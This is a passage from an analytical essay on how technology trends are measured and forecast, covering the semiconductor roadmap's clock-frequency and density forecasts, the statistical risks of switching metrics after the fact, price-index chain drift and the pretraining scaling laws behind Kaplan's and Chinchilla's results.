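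The roadmap's tables show this problem arriving, although the editors didn't draw the conclusion. The 2001 edition forecast that high-performance chips would run on 0.4 volts by 2016. The 2003 edition raised that to 0.8 volts, which alone would quadruple the power needed for switching, because that power is proportional to the square of the voltage. Yet the 2003 edition also raised the clock frequency for 2016 from 28.8 to 39.7 gigahertz (GHz, or billions of ticks a second) and kept the power limit at 288 watts. Other things being equal, the new voltage and frequency together required 5.5 times as much power as the old ones. Switching power also depends on capacitance and the share of transistors in use at any moment, so this doesn't prove that the table was impossible. But a reader who compared the voltage, frequency and power rows in the two editions would have had good reason to doubt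 the clock forecast in 2003.

The editors had already described another way to continue the performance trend, which they called "equivalent scaling". They wrote in their 2001 foreword that traditional scaling was approaching the limits of its materials, and that new materials could deliver gains in electrical performance "similar to the historical trends". In strained silicon, for example, engineers stretch or squeeze the crystal so that charge moves through it more easily, which makes the transistor faster even if its gate isn't much shorter.

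The editors openly switched the roadmap's metric from length to performance and called the new approach "equivalent scaling". They gave it a limited life, expecting the new materials to extend the existing type of transistor by five to ten years. The change made sense for buyers, who had never cared about gate length for its own sake, but the forecasts for length were still wrong. In 2001 the roadmap forecast 25-nanometre gates for 2007, and the 2005 edition forecast 16-nanometre gates for 2011. Intel's gates in 2011 were 26 nanometres long.

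### Clock frequency

Many people relied on the roadmap for clock frequency, but its forecasts were least useful there. The 2001 edition projected a rise from 1.7 GHz in 2001 to 28.8 GHz in 2016, or about 21 percent a year, with faster growth in the first few years and about 17 percent a year after 2007. The 2011 edition reduced projected growth to 4 percent a year, and the 2013 edition kept that rate. A common account misstates this change as a cut from 41 percent a year in the 2001 edition to 4 percent in the 2013 edition. Growth of 41 percent a year is equivalent to doubling every two years, which was roughly the historical pace.

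Andrew Kahng, who co-chaired the working group responsible for these numbers, explains the revisions in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* (2013). Until 2001, clock frequency had doubled with each generation because transistors switched about 1.4 times as fast and designers divided the processor's work into shorter steps, which gave another factor of 1.4. A step lasted 32 basic gate delays in the 180-nanometre generation and about 25 in the next. The practical minimum was about 12, because each step also needs time for overhead. Going from 32 to 12 allows less than one and a half doublings of frequency, so the gains from shorter steps were bound to run out soon.

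The working group saw this coming and removed the second factor from its long-term forecast in 2001. This was good forecasting, like Moore's in 1975, when he expected better use of space to stop contributing. But the group kept the first factor, which depended on Dennard scaling, at 17 percent a year. The 2001 edition had also allowed for 190 watts per chip by 2007. That year, the group recognised that the market wouldn't accept more than about 130 watts and cut the growth in clock frequency to 8 percent. Specialists in transistor design later found that leakage ruled out even the slower improvement they had been planning, and the figure fell to 4 percent.

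This table compares the editions for a single year. Its last row gives the 2013 edition's starting values, which the working group took from data on real products.

| Edition | Clock frequency for 2013 | Metal half-pitch of processors for 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 19.3 GHz | – |
| 2003 | 23.0 GHz | 38 nm |
| 2011 | 7.3 GHz | 27 nm |
| 2013 | 5.5 GHz | 40 nm |

The 2003 forecast for clock frequency was more than four times too high. The comparison is a little rough because the early tables give the speed of the fastest local circuits on a chip, while the later ones give the maximum speed of a processor. But that difference can't plausibly explain a factor of four. Even the 2011 edition's forecast, made only two years ahead, was a third too high.

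By 2007, clock frequencies in real products were visibly levelling off. According to one of Kahng's footnotes, the working group knew this but kept 8 percent growth in its model, because members felt that a forecast of zero would hold back innovation that other kinds of chip needed. The 8 percent was therefore partly a best guess and partly an incentive. To keep power within the limit, the group also had to assume that the share of the chip switching at any moment would fall by 5 percent a year, an assumption Kahng himself describes as "magic".

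That may have been a reasonable choice for a document meant to steer research, but it served the many readers who took the number as a prediction poorly. Government agencies and industry consortia used the roadmap to set research priorities, Kahng writes, and academic papers often opened by citing it. The editors had warned in general terms that the tables contained targets, but readers couldn't tell from this how much to subtract. The clock forecast also hurt engineers inside the industry, because it determined how fast their transistors had to be. For several years they fought leakage to reach speeds that no processor could use. When the forecast came down in 2007, the working group could relax the required improvement in transistor speed from 17 to 13 percent a year.

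### Transistor density

The forecasts for density were much better, but their accuracy varied by edition and measure. The 2003 edition's forecast of the half-pitch for 2013 was within 5 percent of the actual value, while the 2011 edition's forecast for the same year was a third too small. Between those editions, the industry had kept introducing new generations every two years, and the editors had adjusted their forecasts to match.

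Wire spacing was only part of the problem. In *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers* (2014), Chan, Kahng and colleagues compared the roadmap's model with detailed measurements of commercial chips made by the analysis firm Chipworks. The model assumed that density doubled with each generation, but on real chips it had grown by a factor of only 1.6 per generation since about 2008. After three generations at that rate, the model would overestimate density by a factor of almost two. Designers had to leave larger safety margins because tiny transistors vary more from one to the next, and restrictions on printing fine patterns stopped them from using all the space that smaller features offered.

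At 1.6 times per two-year generation, density doubles about every three years, which matches what the 2001 and 2003 editions had forecast for processors. The early roadmaps were therefore a good guide for planning density, while the traditional rule of doubling every generation overestimated growth.

The slowdown hardly showed in the number of transistors per chip. Kahng wrote in 2013 that the roadmap's 2009 model was still accurate for the total number of transistors on a server processor. But the model assumed a chip of 260 square millimetres, and recent server chips had grown to about 530. Manufacturers were adding some of the extra transistors by making chips larger. Moore's law in its most popular form, which counts transistors per chip, can therefore hold for a while after density falls behind, but rising costs and flaws keep chips from growing for long.

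ITRS's *System Drivers Abstract* (2013) introduces another form of equivalent scaling to address the density gap. This "design-based equivalent scaling" covers improvements such as smarter error correction and better power control. In the model, these improvements shrink the area of logic circuits by 7 percent a year until 2019, to 0.63 of the original. The editors chose this value because it would make up for one lost generation of density growth, and they called the projection optimistic.

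The 2013 figure deserves more suspicion than the equivalent scaling of 2001. Moore's "cleverness" in 1975 was also whatever other factors left unexplained, but it came from growth that had already happened. In 2013 the editors calculated how much future improvement they would need to stay on the trend and entered that amount in the model. This gave designers an exact research target, but as a forecast it assumed that the trend would continue.

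### Cost per transistor and computing per dollar

The roadmap assumed that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years while the price per chip stayed constant, making each transistor 29 percent cheaper every year. The 2003 edition applied this rate over fifteen years and projected that the cost of a transistor in an ordinary processor would fall from 53 millionths of a cent in 2003 to 0.29 millionths in 2018.

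The outcome is hard to check because the roadmap never measured manufacturing costs directly. The editors started from average selling prices, subtracted an assumed profit margin of 60 percent for processors, and extended the result into the future. They called the figures "affordable" costs and said they derived them from what the market would need, independently of the forecasts for density and chip size.

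That independence was a weakness, because the two sets of numbers are inconsistent. The same edition expected the number of transistors on a processor to double only every three years. At a constant cost per chip, that makes a transistor about 21 percent cheaper each year. To reach 29 percent, manufacturers would also have had to make the whole chip about 11 percent cheaper each year. The editors hoped that better packaging and system design would make up for the slower growth, but had no forecast showing that the improvements would be large enough.

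After 2007, the industry probably missed the roadmap's target of making transistors 29 percent cheaper each year, though they could still have become much cheaper. Measured density grew 1.6 times per two-year generation, which would have cut the cost of a transistor by about 21 percent a year if a square millimetre of finished chip had always cost the same. Over ten years, a fall of 21 percent a year reduces the cost to about a tenth, while a fall of 29 percent reduces it to about a thirtieth. The actual fall was probably smaller than 21 percent, because manufacturers increasingly had to print each layer in several passes, which raised the cost per area.

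Computing per dollar is closer to what most users care about, and Kurzweil based his reply to Tuomi on it. The 2001 and 2003 editions both noted that consumer electronics typically delivered twice the performance every two years at the same or lower prices. After clock speeds stalled, performance gains had to come from doing more things at once. In 2022 Epoch AI estimated that computing per dollar doubled about every two and a half years among graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. That is a 16-fold improvement over a decade, compared with 32-fold for a two-year doubling, so the trend slowed but survived the end of Dennard scaling.

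The trend survived only for some users. A graphics processor does thousands of similar calculations at once, so a program that can't be split up gains little from it. People training neural networks could count on roughly the old trend, but those whose programs ran one step after another never got the 20 GHz processor they had been waiting for. Expectations for mobile chips also proved too high. The 2011 roadmap projected that their processing power would rise a thousandfold by 2021, but Chan and colleagues report that the next edition projected much slower growth.

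### What should replace the node?

In 2020 Gargini proposed that the industry "return to reality" with a three-number label, GMT. G is the smallest distance from one transistor's gate to the next, M is the smallest distance from one metal wire to the next, and T is the number of tiers, or stacked layers of transistors. A chip of the "5 nm" generation becomes G48M36T1. Multiplying G by M gives an estimate of the smallest area a transistor can take up, here 48 × 36 = 1,728 square nanometres, or about 580 million transistors per square millimetre. The densest circuit that Samuel Moore mentions from this generation, a block of memory, reached 286 million, so GMT describes what the manufacturing process allows rather than the density of real circuits.

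GMT also includes a prediction that could turn out wrong. Gargini expected G and M to stop shrinking around 2029, when lithography reaches its limit. After that, density could only increase through T. Makers of flash storage had already increased density this way, so T isn't just an arbitrary way to keep the numbers moving. The 2013 roadmap gives two paths for flash. In the flat version, the half-pitch is 18 nanometres in 2013 and shrinks to 12 by 2022. In the stacked version, it starts at 64 and shrinks to 26. Either way, the capacity of a chip could double every two years. Judged by half-pitch alone, the stacked chips of 2013 would have seemed about seven years out of date, since the 2005 edition had expected flash to reach 64 nanometres in 2006.

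A group of academics, several with close ties to chipmakers, wanted something broader. The group, which met at the University of California, Berkeley, in June 2019, included the three engineers credited with the fin-shaped transistor that Intel adopted in 2011. Their measure, LMC, also has three parts: the density of logic transistors, the density of main memory, and the density of the connections between the two. A system that combined the best published values would be written as [260M, 200M, 12K], meaning 260 million transistors, 200 million memory cells and 12,000 connections per square millimetre. The group argued that all three densities have grown in balance for decades, in systems from mobile processors to supercomputers, and that together they contribute most to a system's speed and energy efficiency.

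The group also decided that its measure should have "no natural endpoint". Node numbers count down towards zero, and the group's members believed this made the field look finished and discouraged talented students. They wanted numbers that go up with progress.

The worry about students is understandable, and the countdown was misleading, since the numbers approaching zero weren't the size of anything. But it is strange to require that a measurement have no endpoint. Users of GMT can see G and M approaching the limits of lithography. A density has no such limit on paper, so users of LMC would learn about a physical limit only when growth slowed. A slowdown would show in LMC, whose third component has moved in jumps as new ways of packaging chips arrived, and a long pause would be easy to see. The greater danger is in the first component, the density of logic. The group left open how to measure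 it, and the choice makes a large difference because memory built into a processor is much denser than the logic around it. A company could report progress without making any by switching the type of circuit it measured.

Chipmakers had a more basic objection to using any single label. Michael Mayberry, then Intel's chief technology officer, said that no one number could ever capture how good a node is, because customers weigh density against performance and other qualities. Micron, a memory maker, cared most about cost per bit. Arm, which designs processors, had tried to find one figure for logic density but gave up because different kinds of chip contain different proportions of logic and memory. It now measures the density of blocks taken from complete designs. GlobalFoundries, which had stopped developing a 7-nanometre process in 2018, saw little need for a new measure, since only Intel,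 Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC were still competing at the smallest sizes.

A single number could describe progress in chips while gate length, wire spacing, speed and cost all moved together, but not after they diverged. Reporting them separately, as the ITRS editors began to do in 2005, is more accurate, but having several measures makes forecasts harder to judge. If a company can choose among density, speed, power and price, at least one will usually have improved, and the company can present that one as the continuation of the trend. The 2003 roadmap was about right on density but wrong on clock frequency by a factor of four, so someone could have cited it as either a success or a failure. Mayberry thought that an agreed measure, even an imperfect one, would be more useful than the existing node names.

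Forecasters of AI now have a similar choice of measures. In 2026 Epoch AI reported that agentic inference capacity, a measure of how much work AI agents can do on the available hardware, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The new measure is arguably closer to what users want, just as transistor speed was closer than gate length. But a forecast of 4.6-fold growth in compute would still have been wrong, and more compute doesn't explain the remaining factor of about 1.8. If that factor comes from more efficient models and software, further gains depend on how much inefficiency is left to remove. Processor designers gained a factor of 1.4 per generation from shorter steps until the steps could hardly get any shorter, and we can't tell from one year of growth how close AI developers are to a similar limit.

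## When does a change of measure weaken the evidence for a trend?

Chip progress could be measured in several ways, so a company could usually point to a measure that was still improving. A short calculation shows how much it helps to choose a metric after seeing the results.

### Eight metrics and one survivor

Suppose a technology has eight plausible metrics, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of continuing its growth for another decade. The chance that at least one continues is about 94 percent (1 − 0.7^8). A forecaster who names one metric in advance will be right 30 percent of the time, but one who waits ten years and then picks a metric that kept growing can nearly always say that the trend continued. With eight new metrics each decade, the second forecaster has an 84 percent chance of reporting an unbroken thirty-year trend, even though any single metric has less than a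 3 percent chance of growing for that long.

This is survivorship bias, which arises when people count only the trends that kept going. Suppose either some strong force drives the technology and each metric has an 80 percent chance of continuing, or no such force exists and each has a 30 percent chance. Someone who starts out undecided and then sees a metric named in advance continue should raise the probability of a strong force from 50 to 73 percent (0.8 ÷ 1.1). If they learn only that at least one of the eight continued, they should raise it to just 51 percent, because that would nearly always happen even without a strong force.

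The full results are much more informative. If six of the eight metrics continue, the results favour the strong force by about 29 to 1. If exactly one continues, they count against it by about 2,400 to 1. A reader who hears only about the one metric that continued, and not the seven that didn't, will therefore mistake strong evidence against the force for weak evidence for it.

Real metrics aren't independent, since a recession or a physical limit can stop several at once. A simple way to model this is to assume that in some decades all eight metrics continue or stop together, and in the rest they are independent. The share of decades of the first kind then equals the correlation between any two metrics.

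| Correlation between metrics | Chance that at least one of eight continues |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 0.25 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.75 | 46% |
| 1 | 30% |

Choosing a metric after seeing the results helps a trend's defender less as the correlation between metrics rises, and not at all when it reaches 1. In practice, the correlation depends on whether the input or the output measure changes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts of a technology's cost based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts missed in the same direction and by a similar amount, so changing the input measure gives a defender few extra chances to find a trend that fits. But both methods forecast the same output. Output measures can diverge completely, as clock frequency and transistor density did after 2005,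 which leaves much more room to choose a favorable one.

### What the statistics of technology trends show

Technology trends have predictive value, which researchers have measured by hindcasting. They fit a formula only to data from before some past date, then compare its forecast with what happened next. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues did this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) for 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to memory chips, with 10 to 39 years of data on each.

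The researchers tested six formulas. The most accurate was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying the costs of aeroplanes. It predicts that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, came close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it. Its extra parameters had let it fit accidents in the data, and being free to choose among metrics carries a similar risk.

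Moore's and Wright's laws performed alike because production usually grew exponentially too. If production doubles every three years and cost falls by 10 percent a year, then cost falls by 27 percent per doubling (1 − 0.9³), and both laws fit the data equally well. Switching the input measure from years to units produced would have led to almost the same forecasts. The forecasts differ only when the growth rate of production changes. If production suddenly grew faster, only Wright's law would predict a faster fall in cost. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to say which law was right.

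They also included a series only if it "retained a functional unit" throughout. They applied this rule loosely, and acknowledged that a transistor on a modern chip may perform quite differently from one sold separately decades earlier. Still, the rule excludes technologies whose unit was replaced along the way. The finding that progress is forecastable is therefore based on trends that kept their metric, and doesn't automatically apply to a trend whose metric changed.

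Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast the errors should grow. Their basic model is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock with standard deviation σ. A shock has lasting effects because next year's cost starts from this year's. If we fitted an ordinary line instead, we would expect the cost to return to the line after a shock.

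To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond extended the average of the last m yearly changes. The error has two sources. New shocks accumulate, and after τ years they contribute a variance of σ²τ. The estimated slope is also slightly wrong. An average of m changes has a variance of σ²/m, and because the forecaster multiplies the slope by τ, its error contributes σ²τ²/m. The total is

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

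For solar modules, σ was 0.15 and the record had 33 yearly changes. The formula gives these typical errors (one standard deviation, written as the factor by which a forecast is too high or too low):

| Years ahead | Slope from 33 yearly changes | Slope from 5 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 4.5 |

After a change of metric, the right-hand column applies instead of the middle one. Someone who joins five years of a new series to 28 years of an old one has a line with 33 yearly changes, but only five of them concern the quantity being forecast. The older years can help only if there is good reason to think both quantities grow at the same rate.

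The new metric may also be more volatile. Across the technologies in the study, σ was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, measured in logarithms. This gives a σ of about 0.10 for a cost that falls by 10 percent a year, and about 0.40 for one that falls by 39 percent. People who replace a stalled metric usually pick one that is improving quickly, so they should expect larger errors as well as faster progress.

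The hindcasts supported the formula. With m set at five, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. The squared errors grew with time as the model predicts, but they were about twice as large as the basic version allows, because a shock in one year tended to be followed by another in the same direction. Longer histories gave better forecasts, at least up to the 16 years that the researchers could test properly. This is good evidence that a long record is useful, and a forecaster who changes the unit gives up part of that record.

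The sample also had some survivorship bias. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement wasn't statistically significant, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol and maize. They disclosed the exclusions, which fit their interest in technologies that improve. But they judged significance on each technology's full record, which no forecaster at the time could have seen. They checked that their results held for random halves of the remaining 53, but that doesn't show whether the results would have held with the other 13 included.

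The omission probably matters little for the error formula, since the method extrapolates rising costs in the same way as falling ones. It matters more to anyone who cites the study as evidence that technologies in general get cheaper, because a fifth of the original list showed no clear sign of doing so. Even for the technologies that did improve, forecasts more than eleven years ahead tended to overestimate progress, though there is little data at that range.

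### A chain of S-curves

It is reasonable to treat some changes of metric as part of a real trend. Progress in a single technology often follows an S-curve. It is slow while engineers learn to make the technology work, then fast, then slow again near a physical limit. If a successor takes off each time a technology flattens, the envelope (a line drawn over the tops of all the curves) can keep rising even as each curve levels off. For example, if each technology gives a tenfold gain over ten years and the next is ready when those years end, the envelope rises tenfold every decade for as long as successors keep coming.

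As Kurzweil argued, engineers have a strong incentive to develop a successor when a technology's improvement slows. Each extra dollar spent on the old technology buys less improvement, so investment moves towards technologies that can still improve. This would explain how a trend can continue for decades without depending on luck, even though nobody can say beforehand which invention will sustain it.

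I find the mechanism plausible, but it supports less than its defenders often want.

Buyers care about computing per dollar throughout. The envelope argument therefore justifies changing the *technology* while keeping the metric fixed, and someone who believes it can forecast computing per dollar from the start, as Kurzweil did. It offers much less support for forecasting transistor counts and then switching to computing per dollar when the counts fall short.

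Strong demand also doesn't guarantee a successor. Farmer and Lafond found that solar modules became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013. Nuclear electricity, which also reached the market in 1956, generally became two or three times more expensive, and coal has shown no long-term price trend in 150 years. People wanted cheap electricity throughout. Someone who believed in the envelope could easily have bet on nuclear power in 1956, yet could now cite solar modules as evidence of a smooth trend. Even then, Farmer and Lafond expected solar power to take another 10 to 20 years to overtake its competitors, so for half a century the fastest-improving source did little to lower most people's bills.

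A list of all the candidates at the time of each switch, including those that failed, would help distinguish a real envelope from selection after the fact. If investment drives the envelope, the candidates that attracted money should have done much better than the rest, and the money should have arrived before the successor began to improve quickly. If the new metric had already been rising at the same rate for years without extra investment, the switch reflects only a change in what the chart makers chose to plot.

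Cases where demand collapsed would be even more informative, since progress should then slow, but production rarely fell much in the data that Nagy and colleagues collected. They cite work showing that information technologies have improved faster than exponentially over long periods. That fits Kurzweil's version of the envelope, in which doubling times shrink, but it is also evidence against extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The case for an envelope is therefore reasonably good for computing and much weaker for technology in general.

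### When is a revised claim still the same claim?

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied the closely related problem of when scientists may keep a theory that an observation has contradicted. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos (1970) argues that one should judge a whole series of theories, each a revision of the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that supporters of such a series, or research programme, refuse to give up its hard core but are willing to change a belt of auxiliary assumptions. For example, when a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian keeps the law of gravitation and looks for an unseen body that might be pulling on the planet.

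Lakatos calls a revision progressive if it makes new, unexpected predictions and at least some of them turn out to be true. Otherwise it is degenerating. Newton's theory earned its standing partly because Halley used it to predict when and where a comet would return. If a revision removes a contradiction only by changing what the words mean, Lakatos calls it a "content-decreasing (linguistic) reinterpretation", and metric drift can be a revision of this kind.

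For a technology trend, the hard core might be the claim that computing improves exponentially, and the choice of metric is an auxiliary assumption. Moore's 1975 revision was progressive because he derived a slower rate from named causes before the slowdown was visible. A defender who mentions rising density only after clock frequencies have stalled has predicted nothing. Lakatos also requires that a new theory explain the old one's success, so a new metric should account for the years when the old trend held as well as the years since it failed.

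By this standard, even an unbroken trend is weak. Lakatos says that going from "this swan is white" to "all swans are white" is no progress, because it leads only to more white swans. A line that predicts only its own next point has the same defect, unless someone can explain its slope. In another respect, Lakatos is too lenient for forecasters. A degenerating programme can recover, so a metric switch that looks like an excuse today may look like foresight in twenty years, which is too late for a company that needs a number now to plan a factory.

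The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reports that philosophers disagree about whether evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory's author already had it. The eight-metric example suggests that naming a metric before the data come in matters mostly because it limits how many alternatives the author could have tried. If a defender publishes the results for all eight metrics, readers can allow for the selection themselves, and it hardly matters when the metric was named. Few people publish such a list, so naming the metric in advance is usually the best protection available.

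Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" shows why data alone can't determine which quantity to extend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives the standard example. A thing is "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second predicts that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue.

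A technology metric like this is easy to build. For example, "chip pace" could mean clock frequency until the end of 2004 and transistor density from then on. Every measurement before 2005 that supported growth in clock frequency supported growth in chip pace equally well. Someone defending a trend can also choose the switch date after the old metric has failed, whereas Goodman fixed his date beforehand.

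Goodman argued that whether a definition mentions a date depends on the language one starts from, so a ban on quantities with dates in their definitions would not settle which ones to exclude. If "bleen" means blue before the date and green after it, the reverse of "grue", then someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would need a date to define "green", as grue before the date and bleen after it. Disputes about metrics can take the same form. A chip engineer may see computing per dollar as a convenient replacement for transistor counts, while Kurzweil saw transistor counts as only a temporary stand-in for computing per dollar.

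Goodman's own solution is to prefer terms that are better entrenched, meaning that people have used them in more past predictions. For trends, this favours the quantity that forecasters were already using. Calling a new quantity "Moore's law" doesn't make it entrenched, however long people have used the name. The rule is conservative, since even a better metric starts with no history of its own. But a term can inherit entrenchment from one it derives from, so a quality-adjusted price can inherit some from ordinary price.

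A revised forecast makes the same claim as the original if someone could have calculated the new number from the old one. Converting a forecast from miles to kilometres, for example, doesn't change its claim. But a forecast of transistor counts implies nothing about computing per dollar without additional facts about chip prices and designs, which whoever switches metrics has to supply.

### Splices and chain drift

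Statisticians who compile price indexes face this problem every month, because the goods they track keep disappearing. Diewert (2021), in *Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem*, reports that in many economies 2 or 3 percent of price quotes vanish each month. At 2.5 percent, about a quarter are gone within a year. Statisticians therefore splice the old series to a new one in a period when they have data for both. If the index for the old basket of goods rose from 100 to 150 before the splice and prices in the new basket have risen 10 percent since, the joined index stands at 165. A chained index multiplies many such links together.

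Joining two series at a single date sets the level of the new series but doesn't show whether the two grow at the same rate. The lamp maker scaled light per dollar to match lumens in year 3, so the two series would have met there whatever their growth rates. A conversion good enough for forecasting requires data on both measures from several years or several different systems.

Errors in the links multiply. If each of five links is 20 percent too high, the joined series overstates total growth by a factor of 1.2^5, or about 2.5. If the errors are equally large but as likely to be low as high, they partly cancel, and the typical total error is a factor of about 1.5. Errors in technology trends are more likely to compound than cancel, because people look for links that continue the trend.

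An overstatement matters less when the trend is faster. A 2.5-fold overstatement is about 1.3 doublings. In a series that appears to have doubled ten times in twenty years, it shortens the doubling time from 2.3 years to 2.0, which few readers would notice on a logarithmic chart. But if a series appears to have grown fourfold, the same overstatement means it grew only 1.6-fold.

A chained index can be badly wrong even when every link is calculated correctly. Diewert gives an example with two products, each with a price of 1. A shop normally sells 10 units of the first and 100 of the second. It then halves the price of the first product for one period, and customers buy 5,000 units. A Laspeyres index, a standard type, weights each price change by the quantities sold in the earlier period. When the first product's price halves, its weight is only 10 units, so the index falls slightly, to 0.955.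 When the price returns to normal, its weight is 5,000 units, and the index nearly doubles to 1.872, showing an 87 percent rise although both prices are back where they started.

Statisticians call this chain drift. It happens here because the discounted product has a small weight when its price falls and a much larger one when its price recovers. Something similar can happen when people switch a trend to whichever metric is growing fastest. The trend line then includes the new metric's fast years but not the slow years before the switch, and another switch can leave out the slow years that follow.

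Better formulas reduce chain drift without removing it. In Diewert's example, the Fisher index, which averages two types of weighting, ends only 2 percent too low. But *Scanner data, time aggregation and the construction of price indexes* reports much larger discrepancies in real data on 19 categories of supermarket goods. The choice of time interval alone changed the estimates by between 0.3 and 30 percent for a better type of index, and by up to 46,000 percent for a cruder one. Drift can also run in either direction, so one can't correct it by assuming it always runs the same way. Von Auer (2024) finds that a chained index drifts down when households stockpile and up when they smooth their consumption.

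For electronics, drift in chained price indexes tends to exaggerate progress. In *Do Price Deflators for High-Tech Goods Overstate Quality Change?*, Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler (2024) studied American retail sales from 2011 to 2020. The average desktop model disappeared after two years, so comparing the first and last years directly was practically impossible. They compared chained indexes with a benchmark that fits all the years together and gives each model one fixed quality value.

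| Product | Yearly fall in price, chained index | Yearly fall in price, benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| LCD televisions | 26.9% | 17.5% |
| Tablets | 16.7% | 13.8% |
| Notebook computers | 15.7% | 7.6% |
| Desktop computers | 11.6% | 5.7% |

Over ten years, television prices would fall to about 4 percent of their starting value at the chained rate and about 15 percent at the benchmark rate. The differences were small for calculators and dot-matrix printers, which hardly improved. Each link in the chain compares models at a fixed level of quality, but that level rises from one link to the next, and some of the rise ends up in the price index. The exact gaps are uncertain because the benchmark also has critics and the researchers did not clean the data for outliers. Still, when chained prices are used to show how fast computing gets cheaper, part of the trend may come from the chaining itself.

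Diewert (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, recommends multilateral indexes, which compare many periods at once instead of only neighbouring ones. The nearest equivalent for a technology trend is to run the oldest and newest systems on the same test. Where possible, this also checks the links between them, much as the economist Correa Walsh proposed for price indexes in 1901. Suppose one unit of A does the work of two units of B, and one unit of B does the work of three of C. One unit of A should then do the work of six of C. If a direct test gives four, the links overstate the gain by half. Researchers could check exchange rates between different kinds of AI training compute in the same way.

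### Five tests for a change of metric

These arguments lead to five questions about any metric switch.

1. Did someone name the new metric in advance? Naming several doesn't help much. With two independent metrics at 30 percent each, the chance that at least one continues is already 51 percent, so a forecaster who wants a fallback should say which metric comes next and when it takes over.
2. Do the two metrics overlap, with a known exchange rate? The overlap should cover enough years or systems to show whether they grow together, and the uncertainty in the exchange rate belongs in the forecast.
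3. Does the new metric matter for the same decisions? Cheaper parallel computing was little use to someone who had planned around a 20 GHz processor.
4. Could the new metric have failed? Chip generations kept getting smaller names whatever happened to the chips, so the names were no evidence of progress.
5. Has anyone recorded the old metric's failure? A forecaster who makes ten forecasts with a 30 percent chance each should expect about three successes. One who quietly replaces every miss with a survivor from eight candidates will seem to have nine.

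A switch that fails the fourth test provides no evidence for the trend. Failing one of the other tests is less serious, and usually means the new trend has to build its own track record.

The lamp maker's move from lumens to light per dollar shows how much the second test can matter. The founder didn't name the new metric in advance, but the claim could still have failed, because the price could have risen. Buyers who light whole streets care about light per dollar, although a theatre with room for one lamp does not. The strength of the evidence then depends on the old price lists. If the lamp cost eight dollars in every year up to year 3, light per dollar had been doubling all along, and the record contains five doublings. If the price rose from one dollar to eight as the lamp got brighter, light per dollar was flat until year 3, and the record contains only two.

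## What did the pretraining scaling laws predict, and did they stop holding?

The pretraining scaling laws predict a model's loss from the compute, the amount of text and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) used in its training. They don't predict how much compute companies will buy next year, or what a model with a given loss will be able to do. The laws are therefore narrower in scope than headlines implied when they began declaring AI scaling dead in late 2024.

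### The law of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When a model had plenty of text and the right size for its budget, its loss L depended on the training compute C as

L = (C₀/C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11 percent. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^20). This formula treats all of the loss as reducible. But no model can predict natural text perfectly, so the curve must level off somewhere, and later formulas apply the exponent only to the loss above a floor.

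Kaplan and colleagues knew this and estimated where their law would fail. They recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger model and increasing the amount of training text only slowly. At around 8.6 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, that advice leads to a contradiction, because the compute formula predicts a lower loss than their formula for text allows. They concluded that the laws had to break down at or before this point, though the estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

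DeepMind's Gopher model, released less than two years after the 2020 paper, used about 5.8 × 10^23 operations. GPT-5 would have needed a training run of 10^27 operations to continue OpenAI's earlier pattern. That is more than a thousand times the paper's stated limit, so extending the 2020 line that far ignores the range of the original claim.

### Chinchilla and its correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a developer with a fixed budget should divide it between model size and text. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

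L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens.

The 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues recommended using ten times as much computation to train a model about 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both model size and text about 3.2-fold. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each training step. Developers lower it during a run, and the loss improves as they do. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, so their measurements from partway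 through a run, before the rate had been fully lowered, made shorter training look worse than it was. Many of their models were also very small.

DeepMind tested the new advice by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. A group of 73 competitive forecasters had expected the best score to reach 63.4 percent by June 2023, more than a year later.

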